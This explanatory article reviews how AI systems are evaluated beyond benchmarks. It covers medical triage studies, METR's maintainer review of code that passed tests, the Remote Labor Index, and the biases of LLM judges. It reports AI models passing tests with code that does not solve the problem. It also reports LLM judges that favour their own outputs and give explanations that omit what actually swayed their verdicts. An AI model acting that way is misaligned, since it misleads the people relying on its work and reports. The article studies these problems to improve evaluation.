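ChatGPT's advice may not have been much better than laypeople's own judgment. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that language models made the right choice in 57.8 to 76.0 percent of cases and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4 percent. But Ada's result shows that software can improve people's decisions, and there is some support for this from actual patients too. In *Artificial intelligence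 (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study in which an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services.

### Do newer models close the gap?

None of the more recent studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a newer model, so the current size of the gap is unknown. The studies do show whether its causes remain.

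One cause was that models gave advice before they had the facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2026 with current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In that case, later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its reply to the vomiting message.

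A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of conversations with early advice from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Without the instruction, the models still corrected a patient's dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 conversations. The study is small and scripted, and early advice isn't always harmful, but the results suggest that part of the problem is how developers set up the application rather than what the model knows.

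Tests without users can also make a model look worse than it is. In an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to that work, shows that on a single case the required answer format alone can move a model's score between 0 and 100 percent. Real users don't ask for an answer as a letter from A to D. But the reply does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions, found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

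The most favourable results come from hospitals that used the model for a narrower task. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or go without it. Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter for patients who used it alone (3.14 minutes instead of 4.41), and those patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor. Doctors rated the reports at 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual ones. Help from staff made no significant difference.

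This design avoids both losses in the Oxford trial. The chatbot asks the questions, so patients don't have to know which symptoms matter, and a specialist interprets the result. The researchers had also developed the chatbot with patients, nurses and doctors. But the usual report contained only the patient's age and sex, which was easy to improve on, and the main outcomes were time and satisfaction rather than health.

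Google has tried a similar arrangement at a Boston hospital with AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit while a doctor watched live. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), from Live Well News, reports that the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3 percent, and the study had no comparison group.

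In a second Google study, 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a specially designed assistant with a plain chatbot built on the same model. Medical safety was high in all three groups. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't test whether using one is better than preparing without one. Clinicians' ratings and participants' own ratings were not significantly correlated, so a panel of doctors could approve a conversation that left the patient no better prepared.

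These studies suggest that the gap probably remains when people without medical training start the conversation and interpret the advice on their own. It looks much smaller when the system asks the questions and a professional reads the answers. A larger trial could test the first finding directly. A Chinese university finished one with 6,360 participants in July 2025, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial compares AI-assisted searches for health information with ordinary internet searches.

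### When the user is a professional

Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

A large trial in Kenya shows the same difficulty in everyday care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The clinical officers who treated them had a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Half of the officers had a language model built into their patient records. It read their notes as they worked and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

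Officers with the model wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that failure was less likely with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Failures were rarer than they had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

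Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the officers' decisions justified in only 28.4 percent. An evaluation that graded only the model's advice would have produced an excellent score without showing that officers usually didn't follow the advice fully.

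### Testing the person and the model together

All these results have the same explanation. A benchmark gives the model every fact it needs and grades its reply. In use, a person decides which facts to give the model and what to do with the reply, so success depends on both the person and the model.

This matters more when the system relies on the user for information. The shop's refund assistant can look up the order and the delivery date, so the customer doesn't need to mention them. But it can't look up whether the kettle was broken, so a customer who writes only "I want to send this back" might get the terms for an unwanted item and pay for the return postage. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, so a high score is weak evidence that the assistant will ask a real customer whether the item was broken.

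The shop could find out with a small version of the Oxford trial. It would give the assistant 50 cases with all the facts, ask real customers to bring it the same kinds of problems, and ask another group of customers to use the existing help page instead. If the assistant gets 95 percent right with all the facts but 60 percent with customers, a model that scores 97 percent on the full-fact cases won't help much. The shop should first change the questions the assistant asks and how it explains the options. If customers get 65 percent right with the help page, the shop shouldn't install the assistant yet.

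## Would experts accept work that an automatic test marks as correct?

Evaluators can also check a score by asking professionals in the field whether they would accept the model's work. *Benchmarking LLMs for Real-World Applications* (Ashqar, 2025) reports both accuracy and expert opinion for one model in medical diagnosis and traffic engineering. The model was 92 percent accurate at diagnosing diseases and 62 percent accurate at solving multi-step traffic problems. But it overlooked ethical considerations and practical constraints, and its answers were inconsistent when the prompt varied. Experts also criticized the transparency of its reasoning and the technical feasibility of its answers.

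An answer can match the key and still have any of these faults. For instance, an engineer who asks for traffic signal timings might get a plan that correctly minimises delay for cars but leaves older pedestrians too little time to cross.

Ashqar's preliminary framework for finding such faults combines tasks from the field with expert review and a consistency check. Two case studies of one model show that accuracy leaves out things experts care about, but they can't show how often experts would reject an accurate answer. Professionals also find fault with one another's work, so their criticism of a model's work is hard to weigh without a comparison to human work.

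### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a larger study that made such a comparison. It used SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems described earlier, some of which have faulty tests. METR hired four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

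The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where such projects normally discuss changes, and either accepted each change or asked for corrections and gave the main reason. METR told them that some of the authors were human, but not who had written each change.

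The review differed from normal practice in two ways. The automatic checks that usually run on a new change were not available, because METR had to restore each project to its state at the time of the original problem. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them to do their best without the checks. It also made the review easier for the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a good change would normally include.

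METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged (accepted into the code) years before. The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 (68 percent). Most of the rejected ones were probably close, since the maintainers judged the average human change to be about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable. A maintainer's rejection therefore doesn't prove that code is bad, since the projects had already merged all of these changes.

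METR therefore reports the models' results as a percentage of this human baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of a model's changes accepted / share of human-written changes accepted

Maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human changes, so if they accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 34 / 68, or 50 percent. This adjustment makes sense if maintainers reject about a third of good changes, whoever wrote them. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

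After the adjustment for the human baseline, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points, so a study with no human baseline would have overstated the problem by almost half. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems and that the maintainers accepted solutions to about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR describes roughly half of the passing changes as unfit to merge, but the adjusted averages put the share closer to four in ten.

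The online shop could use the method for its refund assistant. The shop could mix the assistant's conversations with those of its staff, remove the names, and ask an experienced supervisor which ones she would have been happy to send. If she approves 72 percent of the assistant's conversations and 80 percent of the staff's, the assistant's adjusted score is 72/80, or 90 percent.

### How solid is the gap?

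The 68 percent baseline comes from 47 changes, so it has a sampling margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The gap between tests and maintainers would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55 percent and about 30 points if it were 81 percent.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the result. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 percent, which would shrink the gap to about 12 points. A higher rate is plausible because OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many problems whose tests reject correct solutions.

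The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may come from the project or from one person's standards. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, but the adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores.

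The study is not a fair comparison between models and human programmers, and METR warns against reading it as one. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. OpenAI points out that problem reports and changes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, or guessed from the style that a model had written others.

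### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give one of three main reasons for rejecting a change, from least to most serious: poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions; damage to other parts of the code; or failure to solve the original problem. The Decoder emphasised in its report on the study that many rejections were for basic functional errors and not only for style, which means the tests had passed code that did not work properly.

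METR also converted both kinds of result into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
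| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons are rough because most SWE-bench Verified problems take people a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the large difference between the last two columns, not the order of the models within a column.

The reasons for rejection are more informative about what changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its changes also passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now worked, though they were badly written. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and its test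 score was barely higher, with 63 passes instead of 60.

GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. It nearly tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, with 61 passes against 63, but a company that chose GPT-5 based on those results would have left its programmers with noticeably more code to clean up.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A model that has never been told a project's conventions will often break them, so a company has good reason to try a model with its own style guide before rejecting it. Missing instructions are a weaker excuse when a model's changes don't solve the problem.

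METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' verdicts improved faster than the test scores. The study includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't measure the gap for the models of late 2026.

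### Rejected work can still be useful

A maintainer either accepts or rejects a change, but a programmer can repair one that isn't ready. METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025 that led to the later one, estimated how long the repairs would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 problems from two other open-source projects and passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR's own researchers read 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

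Four of those 15 had passed the tests. Only one of the four had a fault in its core function, but all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per problem, so about two thirds of the work was already done.

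That estimate is very rough because it rests on four changes and the people who made it had not written the original code. In a separate trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025, so a half-finished change doesn't always save time. But the estimate shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. An evaluator who has already paid an expert to read a piece of work should also ask the expert how long it would take to fix.

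The acceptance rates in METR's two studies are not comparable. The earlier study counted missing tests and documentation as failures. The human solutions to its problems also changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Would a client pay for it?

Programming is unusual in having automatic tests that can be compared with expert opinion. No such test exists for a logo, an advertisement or a floor plan. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this kind of work in which people score the results using their own judgement.

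They collected 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the freelancer had to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company to a recorded voiceover. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

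Mazeika and colleagues first tried to grade the projects with detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards. They instead had three evaluators separately compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and judge more broadly whether it met the brief equally well, such that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, and the majority decided. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

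The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written explanations of why submissions failed. They found that 45.6 percent of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete, 17.6 percent had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8 percent were inconsistent, with some submissions in more than one group. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Most of the successes were in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualisations.

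The scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results up to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the November result.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

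The other models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. With 240 projects, the sampling margin on 41.3 percent is about six points, so chance can't explain the rise. Missing results are also an unlikely explanation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test of Claude Fable 5 after 218 projects, giving it an initial rate of 16.1 percent. Even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, well above that of any earlier model.

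Part of the rise up to July came from better conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. The agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. As with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the difference in conditions makes Claude Fable 5's lead over its rivals harder to interpret.

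Comparing against the same freelancer's work each time helps keep the scores consistent, even though the meaning of "acceptable to a reasonable client" could change in a few years, much as METR expects maintainers' standards to change when AI writes more of their code. But the index has no measured human baseline like METR's 68 percent. Another competent freelancer given the same briefs would probably not match or beat the original work every time, so the human score may be well below 100 percent.

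The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and work that is hard to judge on a web page, such as programming the server side of a website. An agent with a perfect score might still do badly at these kinds of work.

### The price of asking people

An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluators need a combined 137 hours or so to judge one agent on all 240 projects. That is practical for a major release, but Scale Labs acknowledges that the effort makes it difficult to test new agents often.

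The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3 percent, and then used it on two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 percent and 8.3 percent.

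The automatic test still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last one. But a company that used it to decide how much freelance work to give GPT-5.5 would expect almost three times as many usable results as it would get.

One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how such an error can arise. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, something AI agents are still bad at. Newer models are also better at producing work that looks finished, so a judge calibrated on older models, whose failures were more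 obvious, will tend to be too lenient with newer ones.

Project length also can't replace human judgment of the work. In METR's time horizons, longer programming tasks are harder for models, but on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate was no lower for projects that took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at others that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. A client who gives an agent only short jobs to be safe may therefore choose jobs it can't do.

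An employer may also want more than a client does. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that published the test. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. This is compatible with the 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, because a client can use the four projects in ten that turn out well and send the other six to a freelancer, but few employers would keep someone whose work they had to redo that often.

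## How reliable are the judges who replace a fixed answer key?

The Center for AI Safety's automatic evaluator is an LLM judge, and it accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. When no answer key could list every good answer, developers use LLM judges because they cost much less than experts. Their mistakes are harder to spot than those of a program that checks whether a multiple-choice answer is B, and the people who check the judges make mistakes too.

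### From prompt to verdict

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. When it grades a single reply, the prompt contains a customer's request, the assistant's reply and a rubric with criteria such as "States the refund amount". The model writes a short explanation and a verdict in a fixed format, and a program counts the verdicts. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains one request and two replies, and the verdict is A, B or tie.

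Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that single grades estimate how often an assistant is right, while comparisons estimate how often a grader prefers its answers to another assistant's. An assistant could win 70 percent of its comparisons against a poor rival and still be wrong half the time.

The wording of the grading prompt matters a lot for some judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations for which people have voted on the better of two answers. The basic prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. A longer prompt, run once with the answers in each order, told the judge to reason step by step and score each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human votes 58.0 percent of the time with the basic prompt and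 69.5 percent with the longer one. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 65.0 to 65.7 percent.

### Order, length and formatting

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, evaluators show the judge every pair in both orders. Each answer then comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were only 0.2 percentage points from an even split between the two positions, while Qwen 3 8B's were 19.2 points away, so it chose one position about 69 percent of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when it saw the same prompt again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Repeat runs would not have revealed its bias, because it made the same error every time.

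Soumik tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and found a position bias of at most 0.04 in each. Norman and colleagues measured 0.125 for one of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge can easily call a tie between identical answers, whereas position can affect a close choice between different ones.

The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench by 4.7 points. But on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

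Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, and the evidence on it conflicts. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench for all 21 judges. Soumik instead had a model pad 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, then calculated the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the original. Both studies included the same five judges.

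| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for formatting (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The padding test is better evidence of a bias. In ordinary pairs of answers, length and quality vary together, so a judge that favors length would show no correlation if the longer answers were slightly worse. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem is solved, since they used one grading prompt, only English texts, and judges whose step-by-step reasoning was switched off or restricted. Soumik's sample is small, however, and Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance. All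 five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it at least 88 percent of the time, so none ignored content.

The last column of the table comes from pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 percent for the four judges. A developer could therefore raise an assistant's score with these judges by adding such formatting.

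### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answers is a poor test, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with those of neutral graders. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the neutral graders give the same answers 7.9, its self-preference is the difference, 0.6. But a judge that is equally lenient with every model's answers would get the same result.

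There is another difficulty, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) investigate in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model that got a question wrong may not know enough to recognise the right answer, and may vote for its own answer out of ignorance. They looked at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. In a second round they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. Only the additional votes for its own bad answers count as self-preference:

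self-preference = votes for its own bad answers − votes for other models' bad answers

On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave 35.3 percent of its votes to its own wrong answers and about 28.8 percent to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 6.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored −7.6 points, meaning it favored other models' wrong answers over its own.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. About half of the results lost statistical significance, but self-preference remained in the rest. On a set of open-ended instructions, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no self-preference, but in the larger ones it grew with size, reaching 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also found that several leading models clearly favoured their own outputs even though they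 were good at recognising quality.

Labels alone can make LLM judges favour their own selections. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. When labels were added, judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another's, even if the labels were false. Evaluators should therefore hide authorship from the judge. They should also use a judge from a different developer than the models being compared, because earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges can favour other models of their own family.

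### Explanations that omit the cause

A judge's explanations do not always reveal such biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of answers false dates, labelling one answer 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the date either.

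Two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on the factual questions, but the dates influenced them about as much as they influenced the other judges. The study used only 100 pairs from each of two datasets, and all six judges are old models. A 1950 date could be a fair reason to distrust an answer about medicine, but hardly a reason to distrust a short story. The safest course is to remove irrelevant information from the prompt and to test for its influence by swapping labels, since the judges' explanations may not reveal it.

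### Agreement beyond chance

To find out if a judge is any good overall, evaluators compare its verdicts with those of people. The share of matching verdicts can mislead when most answers get the same grade. Suppose two supervisors at the online shop each grade the same 100 conversations with the refund assistant:

| | Second supervisor passes | Second supervisor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor passes | 85 | 5 |
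| First supervisor fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 conversations, which sounds excellent. But each of them passes 90 percent, so even if they had graded at random at that rate, they would both have passed 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1 (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds this expected 82 percent:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

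κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the supervisors agree on only five of the 15 conversations that at least one of them fails. If they had both passed 45 conversations and both failed 45, their agreement would still be 90 percent, but chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80.

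Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the whole gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their 85 percent leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. Soumik counted the ties and measured agreement of 58 to 71 percent on the same test. So judges often miss ties, and evaluators who report agreement should state how they handled them.

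The judges differed much more on harder questions. On MT-Bench, all 21 had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with objectively correct verdicts, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict in 25 percent of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 8 percent on MT-Bench. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge on JudgeBench, the reversal rate there was only 2 percent. A developer who chose a judge by its results on easy conversations could end up with one that is unreliable on hard ones.

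A judge's reliability can also depend on the language of the answers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took good answers in four languages, damaged copies of them, for instance by changing numbers or deleting sentences, and asked a judge to pick the better version. The judge chose the undamaged answer 81.5 percent of the time in English, 83.5 percent in Hindi and 66 percent in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48 percent of the pairs when the order of the two answers was reversed. When the damage consisted of repeated sentences, the judge preferred the longer version in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5 percent) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25 percent). KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten original answers per language, so the results are a reason to check a judge in each language but not an estimate of how well today's best judges perform.

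### When the judge is human

A low kappa between an LLM judge and a person doesn't show which is wrong. Experts often disagree too. The two experts who reviewed the same benchmark articles for Bean and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human code that their own projects had accepted. If two supervisors have a kappa of 0.44 with each other, the shop can't expect much more from an LLM judge. The shop should first find out why the supervisors disagree. One may be failing polite replies that omit the refund date while the other passes them, and a clearer criterion would resolve that.

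People also get tired, and the consistency test works on them as well as on models. The shop can mix ten conversations from the morning into the afternoon's batch and check whether the supervisor grades them the same way. The order of a pair may also sway her, so half of the supervisors should see each pair in reverse order.

Human labels are less independent if the people labelling have already seen the LLM judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed that verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with the judge and makes it look more accurate than it is.

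Experts judging specialised work know what an answer should have contained. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years. A summary that omits this treatment may read well, but an anaesthetist who relies on it could kill the patient. To notice the omission, a grader has to check the full medical record and know why the drug matters. Clegg and colleagues cite studies in which LLM judges were unreliable on questions requiring such expertise, and they recommend human review whenever automatic graders disagree. This will catch some errors, but graders that share a weakness can agree on a wrong verdict.

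### Votes from the public

Public leaderboards replace the expert with a crowd. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor enters any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, not counting ties. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls this "vibes-based evaluation" and notes that investors use the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

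Voters choose their own questions, so the test doesn't go out of date and developers can't memorise an answer key. But a voter who asks about tax law may not know which answer is correct and may choose the more confident or better-looking one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model does long and consequential work. That is plausible, though the two people in Soumik's study preferred formatting much less strongly than most LLM judges did. They favoured it in 57 percent of 60 choices, which is compatible with no preference.

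The site has also been criticised for how it was run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed some companies' models more often, which gave those companies more of the users' prompts and votes. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. It also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

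As with prompts, the highest of many scores is partly luck. The site's operators quote a margin of 27 points either way for one model's score. If 27 identical versions each had a score with that margin, the highest would be about 27 points too high on average.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, argues that new votes soon remove this bias. It calculates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 51.6 percent. LMArena also says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

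LMArena is right that fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for a developer choosing the version that voters like most. The operators consider that choice a benefit of the site, but it is a benefit only if voters prefer better answers.

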